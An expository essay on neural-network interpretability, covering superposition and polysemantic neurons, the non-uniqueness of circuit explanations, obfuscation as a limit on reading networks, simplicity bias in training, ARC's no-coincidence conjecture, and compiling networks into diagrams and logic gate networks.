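Every wire in a drawn circuit carries one bit with one meaning. In the loan circuit, the wire from the inner OR gate carries 1 exactly when the applicant has a steady income or a good repayment record. Training does not force each neuron in a network to have one meaning. Features are properties of the input, such as "mentions a dog" or "is written in French". A neuron often responds to several of them, and a single feature often affects many neurons. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several features that seem unrelated. The best-known example, in the image-recognition network InceptionV1, responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

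### Twelve features in nine neurons

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition. A network in superposition stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons and letting the features overlap. To see how this can work, arrange nine neurons in a square:

| a | b | c |
|---|---|---|
| d | e | f |
| g | h | i |

There is one feature for each row, column and diagonal, counting all six diagonals, including those that wrap around the edge, such as b, f, g. That makes 12 features with three neurons each, and no two features share more than one neuron. An active feature adds 1 to each of its neurons, and a feature's reading is the average of its three neurons.

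If only the top row's feature is active, its reading is 1. The columns and diagonals each cross the top row once, so their readings are 1/3. With two active features, an inactive one reads at most 2/3, so a cut-off of 5/6 still identifies all 12 features correctly. The code can fail with three active features. If the three rows are active, every neuron is at 1 and all 12 features appear to be present.

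These failures are tolerable if few features are active at once. If each feature is independently active for one input in 100, three or more are active together for only about one input in 5,000. But each neuron now belongs to four features, so its value alone doesn't show which of them is present.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a smaller example, in which one number stores two yes/no features as f₁ − f₂. One ReLU recovers the first feature from the positive part, and another recovers the second from the negative part. Both outputs are wrong when both features are active, which happens for one input in 10,000 if each is active for one in 100. Storing one feature and ignoring the other would cause an error for one input in 100. The ReLUs are essential because the best linear formula explains only half of each feature's variance, so a researcher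 who searched with one might wrongly conclude that the features were missing.

A neuron can also be polysemantic without superposition. If one neuron holds f₁ + f₂ and another holds f₁ − f₂, both respond to both features, but half their sum is exactly f₁. There are only as many features as neurons, and a change of coordinates separates the features. The research note *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes this case and two others.

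### Computing ANDs with shared neurons

The square can also compute. For a layer to compute 12 ANDs, each of its own pair of inputs, we can assign each AND to one of the 12 lines, connect both its inputs to the line's three neurons with weight 1, and give every neuron a bias of −1. If the two inputs of one AND are active, its three neurons all output 1. If two inputs from different ANDs are active, at most one neuron receives both, so no reading exceeds 1/3.

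With the cut-off at 5/6, nine neurons compute all 12 ANDs correctly when at most three inputs are active. Four active inputs from different ANDs can cause a false positive, because three of them can each switch on a different neuron on the fourth input's line.

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) describes a layer that computes the AND of every pair of m inputs. With one neuron per pair, a thousand inputs would require about 500,000 neurons. The layer instead connects each neuron to a random subset of the inputs and gives it a bias of −1, so it responds when at least two of its inputs are active. Averaging all the neurons connected to both inputs x and y gives x AND y, with a small error from other active inputs.

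The number of neurons grows only like (log m)⁸/ε², where ε is the largest error allowed. For very large m this is far fewer than one neuron per pair, but Shi and colleagues point out that (log₂ m)⁸ is already about 25 billion for a million inputs. With an allowed error of 0.1 and no further constant factor, the formula gives 2.5 trillion neurons, compared with 500 billion for one neuron per pair.

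Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved limits on such savings. They consider a network design that can compute any ordered list of m′ ANDs, given the right weights. Different lists need different weights, and m′ ANDs can be ordered in m′! ways, so the weights must hold at least log₂(m′!) bits. For a million ANDs that is about 18.5 million bits, which would fill a square layer of about 1,500 neurons at 8 bits per weight.

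In general, a network with a fixed number of layers needs at least on the order of √(m′ log m′) neurons to compute m′ ANDs, even if it is allowed some mistakes. Adler and Shavit give a construction with on the order of √m′ × log m′ neurons that makes no mistakes when at most two inputs are active. The number of ANDs a network can compute therefore grows roughly with its number of weights. Storing features takes far fewer neurons, since the number of features that n neurons can store grows exponentially with n if only a few are active at once.

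The layer for all pairs uses fewer neurons than this lower bound because it computes a single function, "all pairs in a fixed order". The counting argument behind the bound applies only to a design that has to handle every list.

Hänni and colleagues also sketch a proof that a network of width d can imitate a circuit about d^1.5 gates wide, if few of the circuit's signals are 1 at any time. Ignoring logarithmic factors, a network 1,000 neurons wide could imitate a circuit about 32,000 gates wide, so its neurons could not match the gates one to one. They prove that a wide enough layer with random weights already makes every AND readable. Finding a formula that reads x AND y from a trained network is therefore weak evidence that the network uses x AND y for anything.

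### Codes in trained networks

Training may not find these constructions. In an early experiment, 50 neurons seemed to learn the ReLU of each of 100 inputs. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2026) attributes this to a side effect of the network's design, which mixed other inputs into the target answers. Without the mixing, the advantage disappeared. *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) reports that a network trained to minimise the squared error learned only half of the functions. When trained on the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors more, the network learned all 100 about equally well. According to Shi and colleagues, each function was spread over five to seven of the 50 neurons.

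In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) looked for such codes in networks trained on Boolean formulas. One network had 16 inputs, 16 hidden neurons and one output. Its target formula was an OR of eight ANDs, including (x₃ AND x₁₁) and (x₉ AND x₁₃), with every input in exactly one AND. The training set contained 30,000 random 16-bit inputs, each containing two to six 1s.

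The table of first-layer weights looks random until the columns of paired inputs are placed side by side and only the neurons that push the output towards yes are kept. In each of these neurons, the two inputs of a pair have almost the same weight. For example, x₃ and x₁₁ both have positive weights on neurons 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15. The biases are negative, so one active input has little effect on its own. Adler and colleagues call the set of neurons that a pair shares a feature channel. They call their method combinatorial interpretability, because it relies mainly on the pattern of positive and negative weights and doesn't require running the network.

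Neuron 4 belongs to the channels of four ANDs, so it also responds to x₃ and x₄, which come from different ANDs. But x₃ and x₄ share only two neurons, while x₃ and x₁₁ share six. The neurons that push the output towards "no" provide another check on which inputs are paired. In these neurons, paired inputs tend to have opposite weights, so the neurons respond when only one input of a pair is present.

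Adler and colleagues could recover the formula from the weights alone by ignoring the signs and matching each input with the one whose weights correlated most strongly with its own. In tests on ten random formulas for each network size, the method found nearly every pair whenever the network had enough training data to learn the formula well. The method requires knowing beforehand that the formula consists of pairs.

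The network had 16 neurons for eight ANDs, enough to give each AND its own neuron, but training still produced overlapping codes. Adler and colleagues suspect this is because there are far more ways to arrange overlapping codes than separate ones.

They also measured how many ANDs a network can hold, with each AND taking four of 32 inputs. With 16, 32 or 64 hidden neurons, errors began to build up when the number of ANDs reached roughly the number of neurons. About half the neurons push the output towards yes, and about half of their weights are positive, so a network with j neurons and ℓ inputs has about jℓ/4 positive weights for the codes. An AND uses four of these weights on each neuron in its channel, so with k ANDs, each channel can have about jℓ/(16k) neurons.

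With 32 neurons, 32 inputs and 32 ANDs, the formula gives two neurons per AND, almost exactly what the trained networks had. Networks with fewer than about 32 neurons made errors, so the limit was roughly one AND for every 32 first-layer weights. No network reliably computed many more ANDs than it had neurons, so the networks used overlapping codes but did not achieve the reduction in neurons that the theoretical constructions do.

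A trained network may also use different gates from those in the formula it learned. One network, trained on an AND of eight ORs such as (x₃ OR x₁₁), learned to detect pairs in which both inputs were 0 and to output false if there were any. This is logically equivalent to the formula, but someone looking for neurons that compute the original ORs would not find them.

Nearly all of these networks had a single hidden layer, and the researchers knew the right answer in advance. The results show that a polysemantic network can be completely readable, but they don't show that the method would work on a large network.

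### The dispute about large models

Researchers disagree about how much superposition matters in large networks. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published by the AI company Goodfire, argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1, and that the neuron for cats and cars detects a V shape they share. It reports that in a network with a better architecture but the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, quotes two sceptics. Chris Potts of Stanford regards the essay as little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks that more than 99.99% of what goes on inside the best models is still a mystery to researchers.

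Some experiments support a more optimistic view of neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about 200 neurons in a language model with 8 billion weights account almost completely for its choice between verb forms such as "is" and "are". Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the output instead of what activates them. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. One neuron adds "John" in response to both a question about a password-cracking program and one about the author of a Gospel, so it looks polysemantic only when judged by what activates it.

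Even neurons that can be read need not act like gates. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, whereas in a circuit without redundant gates, changing one gate can be enough to make its output wrong.

### Several circuits for one network

A network may also fit several different circuits equally well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. In one that learned XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons, they found 85 different parts that each compute XOR perfectly when the rest of the network is removed.

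They then interpreted the neurons in each part as logic gates by choosing which outputs count as false and which as true. For instance, ReLU(x + y) outputs 0, 1 or 2. It is an OR gate if both 1 and 2 count as true, but an AND gate if only 2 does. In the two-neuron XOR network, only the OR reading fits the next layer. In the larger network, the 85 parts had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

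Starting from a formula didn't lead to a single reading of the neurons. XOR can be written in many ways, including (x OR y) AND NOT (x AND y) and (x AND NOT y) OR (y AND NOT x). Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate formulas and looked for neurons that matched their intermediate steps. To count as a match, replacing a neuron's value with one from another input also had to change the output as the formula predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, with some for each formula.

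As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches from 8 to 3,700. Networks that had to learn several gates at once had fewer explanations, perhaps because they had less spare capacity, but this effect levelled off after four gates.

Language models show similar ambiguity. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports it in models with up to 1.4 billion weights. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked three small models questions such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. To answer "Scar", a model must first identify Simba as the main character. Yavuz selected 12 neurons for each question and set them to the values they had when the model was asked only for the main character. In most cases the model then preferred the intermediate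 answer, here "Simba".

Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases where the whole group changed the model's preference, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it alone. This was more common when the model had been less confident in its original answer.

A second experiment by Yavuz shows that such tests can mislead. Setting 12 neurons to zero reduced a model's preference for the correct capital city by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' values with their values from questions about other capitals changed almost nothing. The model depended on some signal from these neurons, but there was no evidence that they held information about the particular city.

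Méloux and colleagues consider the reply that an explanation doesn't have to be unique to be useful. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. Similarly, an engineer who wants to correct a network's behaviour can use any explanation that leads to a successful repair.

The reply is less convincing if a bank has to tell an applicant why it refused a loan, because two equally accurate circuits might suggest different reasons. The choice between them may then depend on the analyst. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices researchers make when analysing circuits, and concluded that the evidence does not hold up under defensible changes in method.

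### What linear weights and tree paths leave open

A linear model has only one set of weights, and each weight belongs to a named input. But a weight describes how the score changes when one input changes and the others stay the same, and in real data inputs often change together.

Suppose a lender records each applicant's income twice, from payslips and from tax returns, and the two figures agree for everyone in the data. Weights of 1 and 1 then give the same scores as weights of 5 and −3. The second model appears to penalise income reported on a tax return, but both models fit the data equally well.

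A weight can even change sign when the lender adds another input, as in Lipton's flu example. Suppose people's ability to repay equals their income minus their debts, and debts are usually about half of income. A model with both inputs gives debts a weight of −1. If the lender leaves out income, the weight becomes about +1, because people with larger debts tend to earn more. Both weights correctly describe their own models, but someone who read the second as the effect of borrowing would wrongly conclude that taking on more debt with the same income makes a person better able to repay.

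Decision trees are not unique either. Twelve trees, each with five tests, compute the loan rule and differ in the order of the tests. For an applicant with all three facts, one tree approves after checking income and repayment record, and another after checking income and the guarantor. But these trees are different models, whereas the rival explanations of the XOR network all describe the same one. The bank uses one tree, and an applicant's path through it shows exactly which tests the bank applied.

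Even that path can include a fact that made no difference. In the original loan tree, an applicant with no steady income but a good record and a guarantor goes through three tests. The path begins with the missing income, but the record and the guarantor would have secured the loan with or without a steady income.

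## Are trained networks as hard to understand as the worst circuits?

Trained networks are probably easier to understand than the worst circuits. Training tends to find simple functions, while the most unreadable circuits known are ones that people scrambled on purpose. But much of the evidence comes from tiny networks, and a function that a computer can describe briefly may still be impossible for a person to follow.

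### Circuits that nobody can read

Obfuscation means rewriting a program so that it still works but nobody can see how. The version cryptographers study most is indistinguishability obfuscation. An obfuscator turns a circuit into another circuit that gives the same output for every input and is at most polynomially larger. It is secure if, for any two circuits of the same size that compute the same function, no efficient algorithm can determine which one the obfuscator started from.

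A truth table for the loan rule already hides which circuit the bank used, because every circuit for the rule has the same table. With 60 facts, though, the table would have more than a billion billion rows, so the obfuscator has to do the same with a circuit of manageable size.

Ideally, the scrambled circuit would reveal nothing beyond its outputs, but a 2001 result rules this out in general. As *Obfuscation* (Buterin, 2026) explains, anyone who holds a program's code can do things they couldn't do by submitting inputs, such as running the program on its own code. The weaker definition guarantees only that an obfuscated circuit reveals no more than any other circuit of the original's size that computes the same function. If any of those circuits hides a fact, the obfuscated one does too.

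Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, proved that obfuscation is possible for all circuits of polynomial size, provided that four problems are hard enough:

- In certain groups built from elliptic curves, given gᵃ and gᵇ, tell gᵃᵇ from a random element.
- Tell a system of linear equations with a small error in every equation from random numbers (learning with errors, or LWE).
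- Do the same when most equations are exact but a few are completely wrong (learning parity with noise, or LPN).
- Tell random bits from the output of a generator that stretches a short random string, even though each output bit depends on only a few input bits.

"Hard enough" means that attacks need more than 2^(n^c) steps for some fixed c above 0, where n measures the size of the problem. The exponential time hypothesis isn't on the list, so its refutation in October 2026 doesn't directly affect the theorem, and neither does the simpler refutation that Cook (2026) reported in November in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

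Other recent results come closer. *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (Hu, 2026) gives an algorithm that solves some versions of LWE in about 2^(n/ln ln n) steps, which is still slow enough to be consistent with the assumption. *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách* (kjfriedo), a Slovak-language news item, reports new subexponential attacks on the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm. *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (Brumfiel, 2026) reports an attack on lattice-based encryption, the family that includes LWE, though experts say it may never be usable. It isn't clear whether the elliptic-curve or lattice attacks apply to the versions of the problems that obfuscation needs.

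Obfuscation is also far too slow to use. Buterin (2026), in *Obfuscation (Part II)*, estimates that the most conservative designs would take longer than the lifetime of the universe to run. A newer design, diamond iO, is much faster but still infeasible, and it relies on less tested assumptions.

The theorem extends to neural networks through the gate constructions. An obfuscated circuit consists of ordinary gates, and a program can quickly replace each one with a neuron. Anyone who could efficiently read the resulting network could also efficiently read the obfuscated circuit by converting it first. If the four assumptions hold, a network can therefore have behaviour that no efficient method of inspection can reveal. Someone could build such a network, but the theorem doesn't establish how often gradient descent would produce one.

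### What random networks compute

A yes/no rule about seven true-or-false facts has a truth table with 128 rows, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible rules, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. If a network with random weights were equally likely to compute any of them, the rule that always answers no would almost never occur.

Even a single neuron with random weights often rejects everyone. Suppose the neuron approves when a weighted sum of the seven facts is above zero, and each weight is equally likely to be positive or negative. It rejects everyone when all seven weights are negative, which has a 1 in 128 chance of happening.

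In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2018) drew random weights for networks with seven inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLUs and one yes/no output. They computed each network's truth table and counted how often each table appeared. In a sample of ten billion networks, some truth tables appeared many times. If all truth tables had been equally likely, the sample would almost certainly have contained no repeats.

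To measure a rule's complexity, they wrote its 128 outputs in a row and calculated the string's Lempel-Ziv complexity, which depends on how many new patterns appear from the start of the string to the end. A string of 0s has almost no new patterns, and a random string of this length has about 20. Only rules with low complexity appeared often. Networks that the researchers trained on more complex rules also made more mistakes on unseen inputs.

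A slight preference for simple rules wouldn't have much effect, because complex rules are exponentially more numerous. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard et al., 2023) found that the preference is also exponential, and strong enough to offset the greater number of complex rules. In networks that used the activation function tanh instead of ReLU, making the random weights larger weakened this preference by pushing the network into a chaotic regime, where small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer. At the extreme, every rule becomes equally likely. Networks that started in the chaotic regime were much worse at completing a simple truth table from part of it.

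Random ReLU networks, by contrast, tend to make the representations of different inputs more similar as they pass through the layers. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) analyses this effect in very wide networks. With the paper's standard settings, two inputs that start out uncorrelated have a correlation of 0.32 after one layer of ReLUs, 0.68 after four and 0.87 after ten. Subtracting about 0.4 from the output of every ReLU removes the effect, so the network's outputs for different inputs become nearly independent.

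Biases can cancel that subtraction, so networks with and without it can compute the same functions. But random weights with zero biases give simple functions in one case and nearly random ones in the other. The tendency towards simple functions therefore depends on which weights are likely, not on which functions the networks can compute.

### Far fewer pieces than the maximum

Another way to measure a ReLU network's complexity is to count the linear pieces in its graph. The ten-layer sawtooth network has 1,024 pieces from only 20 neurons. By contrast, Hanin and Rolnick proved in 2019 that in random networks, the average number of pieces along a straight line through the inputs grows only in proportion to the number of neurons, however deep the network is. A random network with 20 neurons would therefore average something like 20 pieces along such a line.

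Hanin and Rolnick also counted the pieces during training, and the number stayed far below the exponential maximum, even when the task was to memorise. This is some of the best evidence that trained networks use only a small part of their expressive power.

There may still be too many pieces for anyone to read. Hanin and Rolnick proved a bound for random networks that, over the whole input space, grows like the number of neurons raised to the power of the number of inputs. With 1,000 neurons and ten inputs, the bound allows on the order of 10²³ pieces.

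### Parity is easy to compute and hard to learn

Twenty neurons can compute the parity of 20 inputs, but gradient descent has great difficulty finding such a network. Suppose there are 50 yes/no inputs, the right answer is the parity of k of them, and training has to find which k inputs matter. There are 19,600 possible sets if k is 3, and about 10 billion if k is 10.

Partial success doesn't help in this search. Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so a network that computes the parity of nine of the ten relevant bits does no better than guessing. The same fact weakens the gradient, because each training step depends on how strongly the right answer correlates with functions of the inputs determined by the current weights. Different parities are uncorrelated, so no function can correlate well with many of them. On average the correlation is at most about 1 divided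 by the square root of the number of candidates, or 0.7% for three relevant bits and 0.001% for ten. Detecting a correlation that small takes roughly as many examples as there are candidates.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved a result of this kind in 2017. In their experiments, networks large enough to compute the answer did no better than chance once there were about 30 inputs. Barak and colleagues had more success in 2022 when only a small number k of the n input bits were relevant. Their networks seemed to make no progress for a long time, then learned the rule abruptly after a number of steps that grew roughly like nᵏ.

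Some methods can learn parity easily. Each example gives one linear equation in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, so 60 or so examples and Gaussian elimination are usually enough to identify the relevant bits among 50. If some of the answers are wrong, elimination fails and nobody knows a fast replacement. This noisy problem is the original form of LPN, and one of the assumptions behind obfuscation is that a version with larger numbers is hard. Gradient descent struggles with parity even when every answer is right, so it seems unlikely to find an obfuscated circuit by accident.

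Parity also shows that simplicity depends on the measure. The truth table for the parity of 20 bits has about a million entries, but Lempel-Ziv parsing finds only about 40 new patterns in it, compared with more than 50,000 in a random table. By that measure parity is very simple. Networks still rarely compute it, because flipping any single input bit changes its output, and the functions that random networks most often compute tend to be much less sensitive.

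### Networks trained on logical formulas

Networks have little trouble fitting more ordinary logic. In *Certifiable Boolean Reasoning Is Universal*, Li, Kratsios and colleagues (2026) trained ReLU networks on the complete truth tables of randomly generated formulas. Networks with about 370 weights on average reproduced every row for 98.7% of the formulas, and networks with about 1,150 weights did so for 99.9%. Because training covered every row, the scores measure how well the networks fit the formulas, not whether they could fill in missing rows.

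Li and colleagues then checked whether the neurons behaved like gates. A gate has only two outputs, so they counted the neurons that took at most two values across the whole truth table. Only about 11% of neurons in the first layer did, and about 20% across all hidden layers together. They conclude that there is reason to doubt whether such networks compute as circuits do.

However, the test is stricter than readability requires. The neuron ReLU(x + y) in the XOR network fails it, even though the neuron only counts how many of its inputs are 1. The result is good evidence that training seldom finds gate-by-gate designs, but it doesn't measure how hard it is to read the designs that training does find.

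### Does every surprising circuit have an explanation?

Even if training avoids the worst circuits, the networks it finds might still have no explanation. In 2025, the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* proposed a conjecture that, if true, would be evidence against this. The conjecture was inspired by the mathematician Timothy Gowers's informal principle that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it.

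The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, which have as many outputs as inputs and never give two inputs the same output. For a circuit with 3n bits, the question is whether any input that ends in n zeros produces an output that also ends in n zeros. If n is 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the outputs were random, each would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of ending in ten zeros too, so we would expect about 1,024 matches. The chance of no match would be about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵.

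Some circuits do have no matches, and the reason can be obvious. If a circuit simply flips every bit, an input ending in zeros always gives an output ending in ones. The conjecture is that there is always some such reason, and that it is short enough to check. More exactly, there is a polynomial-time verifier that takes a circuit and a proposed explanation, such that:

- every circuit without a match has an explanation of polynomial length that the verifier accepts;
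- for 99% of random reversible circuits, the verifier accepts no explanation.

If the 99% were 100%, the statement would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most theorists think is false. The 1% lets the verifier accept some circuits that have matches despite good reasons to expect none. For example, a circuit might leave the first n bits unchanged and thoroughly scramble the other 2n. Whether an input gives a match then depends only on those 2n bits. Of their 2ⁿ settings that end in n zeros, about one is expected to give a match, and the chance that none does is about 37%. The verifier has to accept the circuits of this type that have no matches, so it may also accept many that have some.

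Obfuscation doesn't refute the conjecture. For an obfuscated circuit that has no matches, an explanation could consist of the original circuit, the reason it has no matches, and the obfuscator's random choices. The verifier could repeat the obfuscation and check that it produces the same circuit. Such an explanation would exist and be easy to check, but nobody could feasibly work it out from the obfuscated circuit alone.

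Nobody seems to have proved or refuted the conjecture as of early December 2026. The Alignment Research Center suspects that the conjecture, if true, can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics. The March 2025 post *amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture* shows that, with one further assumption, the conjecture implies much stronger versions of itself. Dunbar and Aaronson propose a version for random neural networks with the shifted ReLU, where the coincidence is that no input in a given set makes all the outputs negative. They think a proof that the original conjecture is false would be evidence that inscrutable circuits are common, and that we should expect to find them inside AI models.

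The Alignment Research Center's own work has moved to a more concrete goal, set out in *Competing with sampling*. The centre is looking for ways to estimate a network's average output from its weights, at least as accurately as running the network on random inputs would. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, from June 2026, reports that the centre has a method that beats this sampling for simple networks with random weights. For trained networks, such a method would have to account for structure in the weights, and the centre did not yet fully understand any non-trivial case of this.

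On 4 December 2026, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues reported in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that an internal OpenAI model had disproved the stronger conjecture that such estimates can always be strictly better than sampling by a certain measure. They checked the counterexample in Lean. It does not disprove the weaker principle, and they describe it as only a small setback for the programme.

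The June post also accepts that obfuscated weights would defeat this kind of analysis in the worst case. To avoid this problem, it proposes watching the network during training and recording each structure as it forms, which would supply the kind of history needed to explain an obfuscated circuit.

### From seven bits to large models

The seven-bit experiments relied on listing all 128 possible inputs. This is impossible for a language model, so researchers need indirect measures of complexity for larger networks. Valle-Pérez and colleagues used the share of inputs that have a close neighbour with a different answer. In more realistic networks, functions with a lower share were also more probable, which suggests that the bias towards simplicity isn't limited to tiny networks.

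But training favours simple functions only among those that fit the data, so if the data are complicated, the simplest function that fits may be complicated too. A network that has to predict text in fifty languages, for example, can't be as simple as a rule that rejects everyone.

Short descriptions can also be useless to a person. The June post gives the example of AlphaZero, a network that learned board games by playing against itself. In principle, a short computer program containing the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed completely describes the network. Someone who wanted to know why AlphaZero made a particular move would learn almost nothing from that program. The Alignment Research Center wants explanations that computers, rather than people, can use for tasks such as estimating the risk of rare failures.

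Simplicity isn't always desirable. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) points out that learning can produce a simpler, less accurate model instead of an accurate but more complex one, and argues that this could be dangerous when the aim is to teach an AI system human values. A lender could have a similar problem if its model relied on postcode alone because that predicted repayment nearly as well as a careful assessment of each applicant.

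The most encouraging evidence about large models comes from examining their neurons. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons in language models can be described concisely, and that the descriptions help predict when the neurons will fire. Cammarata thinks that most neurons are now understandable even in models with trillions of weights. Neurons in an obfuscated network would presumably not be this easy to understand. However, if a model had ten million neurons, describing each in ten words would take 100 million words, and the descriptions still wouldn't explain how the neurons work together.

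## Can a network be rewritten or trained as a circuit that people can read?

Researchers have rewritten some small networks exactly as diagrams or logical formulas, and trained others as circuits from the start. Computers can work with the results, but few are short enough for a person to read. Researchers have also found readable circuits for particular tasks in large language models, though these circuits cover only a small part of what the models do.

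### Compiling a network into a diagram

A neuron that works as a threshold gate computes a Boolean function, whatever its weights. Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020), in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, give the example of a neuron that outputs 1 when

1.15a + 0.95b − 1.05c ≥ 0.52.

Either a or b is enough when c is 0, but the neuron needs both when c is 1. The paper shows how to compile whole networks of such neurons into diagrams that make explanation queries quick to answer.

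The program compiles each neuron separately into a diagram. It tests the inputs in a fixed order, keeps a running total, and lets two branches rejoin if they have the same total after the same tests. The diagram for the rule that requires 11 yeses out of 21 needs only 121 tests, while a tree needs 705,432 leaves. The saving depends on branches sharing totals, and with arbitrary decimal weights, nearly every branch may have its own. The upper bound on the diagram's size then grows like 2^(n/2) for n inputs. Rounding the weights to a few digits lets more branches share a total.

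Connecting these diagrams in the same way as the neurons gives a Boolean circuit for the whole network, but most questions about that circuit are still hard to answer. The program therefore converts it into a sentential decision diagram (SDD), a type of circuit that meets strict versions of two conditions: the inputs to an AND gate depend on separate facts, and no two inputs to an OR gate are 1 at once.

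The loan circuit (x₁ AND x₂) OR (x₃ AND (x₁ OR x₂)) breaks the second condition, because an applicant with all three facts satisfies both sides of the main OR. Two possible applicants satisfy the left side and three satisfy the right, for a total of five, but the bank approves only four. Replacing the inner OR with XOR preserves the loan rule and removes the overlap, so the count becomes 2 + 2 = 4. In a circuit that meets both conditions, a program can count approvals by multiplying at every AND and adding at every OR.

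Shi, Shih and colleagues tried this on a network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s in 16 × 16-pixel black-and-white images (256 bits). The network had two layers of small filters and one output neuron, and it classified 98.74% of images correctly. Its SDD had 5,900 nodes and 28,735 connections. For one image of a 0, the smallest sufficient reason was three white pixels. When the researchers kept those pixels and filled in the rest to look like a 1, the network still classified the image as a 0.

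They also compared two networks of the same design that distinguish 1s from 2s. The networks had similar accuracies, 98.18% and 96.93%, but their diagrams had 1,298 and 203 nodes respectively. Averaged over all 2²⁵⁶ possible images, which are too many to list, reversing an answer takes 11.77 pixel changes in the more accurate network and 3.62 in the other. On real test images the difference was smaller, with 4.47 changes in the more accurate network and 2.61 in the other.

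The method scales poorly. In another test, a single neuron took all 256 pixels as inputs. It was still 98.6% accurate with its weights rounded to two digits, but the diagram grew exponentially with the number of digits. At five digits, the program ran out of memory in all ten trials. A single neuron like this is a linear model, and counting the inputs that a linear model accepts is #P-complete when the weights are large, so a diagram that makes counting easy often has to be huge.

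Compilers have improved since, but they still cannot handle large networks. According to *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* (2026), no SDD compiler can handle the formula for a 6 × 6 Sudoku. A compiler for a less restricted type of diagram can, but it fails on the ordinary 9 × 9 puzzle. Other programs check a network by calculating bounds on its neurons' outputs instead of compiling it. *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (2025) notes that these programs work on much larger networks, but that tools in the annual verification competitions have repeatedly given wrong results.

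Even an exact diagram describes only which answers the network gives, not how it calculates them. Méloux and colleagues listed 56 formulas for XOR and found that four of them matched the internal steps of the same small network.

### Breaking a classifier into linear conditions

A ReLU network with real-valued inputs can also be written exactly as a logical formula. As we saw earlier, the network that outputs yes when ReLU(x) + ReLU(y) is at least 1 is equivalent to an OR of three linear conditions. Subtraction produces an AND. ReLU(x) − ReLU(y) is at least 1 exactly when x ≥ 1 and x − y ≥ 1, because ReLU(y) is the larger of 0 and y, so x must be at least 1 more than both.

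*Deep Networks as Logical Circuits* (Snyder and Vishwanath, 2019) extended this to any number of layers. The full formula has a condition for every combination of active and inactive neurons, but most of these are redundant when the data is simple. A network with about 700,000 parameters, trained on points in a plane, reduced to an OR of six linear classifiers.

The circuits were more complicated for networks that sorted handwritten digits into 0–4 and 5–9. Snyder and Vishwanath ran labelled images through the intermediate classifiers and found that many picked out individual digits, although training had only used the two groups. One network classified all its training images correctly but only 78% of test images, largely because it put 45% of the test 4s in the wrong group. They traced this to a classifier that had memorised the 4s in the training set, even though they had only partly interpreted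 the circuit. Replacing that classifier with a newly trained one cut the error on 4s to 9% and raised overall accuracy to 83%.

### Training a network made of gates

Another approach is to train a circuit directly instead of translating a network into one. Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues (2022) do this in *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*. They connect the gates at random, keep the connections fixed, and use gradient descent to choose which of the 16 possible two-input gates goes in each position.

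During training, each gate works with numbers between 0 and 1, treated as probabilities, which makes it differentiable, as gradient descent requires. For inputs a and b, AND becomes ab, OR becomes a + b − ab, and XOR becomes a + b − 2ab. Each position also has 16 adjustable numbers, one for each possible gate, which softmax turns into weights that add up to 1. The position's output is the weighted average of all 16 gates' outputs.

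Suppose a position is 60% AND, 30% OR and 10% XOR, with negligible shares for the rest. For the inputs (1, 0), AND gives 0 and the other two give 1, so the output is 0.4. If the correct output is 0, one gradient step of size 1 on the squared error raises the share of AND to about 67% and lowers the output to 0.33. After training, the program keeps only the gate with the largest share in each position. By then, one gate has nearly all of the share in most positions, and on the handwritten-digit data set MNIST this step changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

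To classify an image, the network has a group of output gates for each possible answer and chooses the group with the most 1s.

| Data set | Version | Gates | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 2022, small | 48,000 | 97.69% |
| MNIST | 2022, large | 384,000 | 98.47% |
| MNIST | 2024 | 1.27 million | 99.35% |
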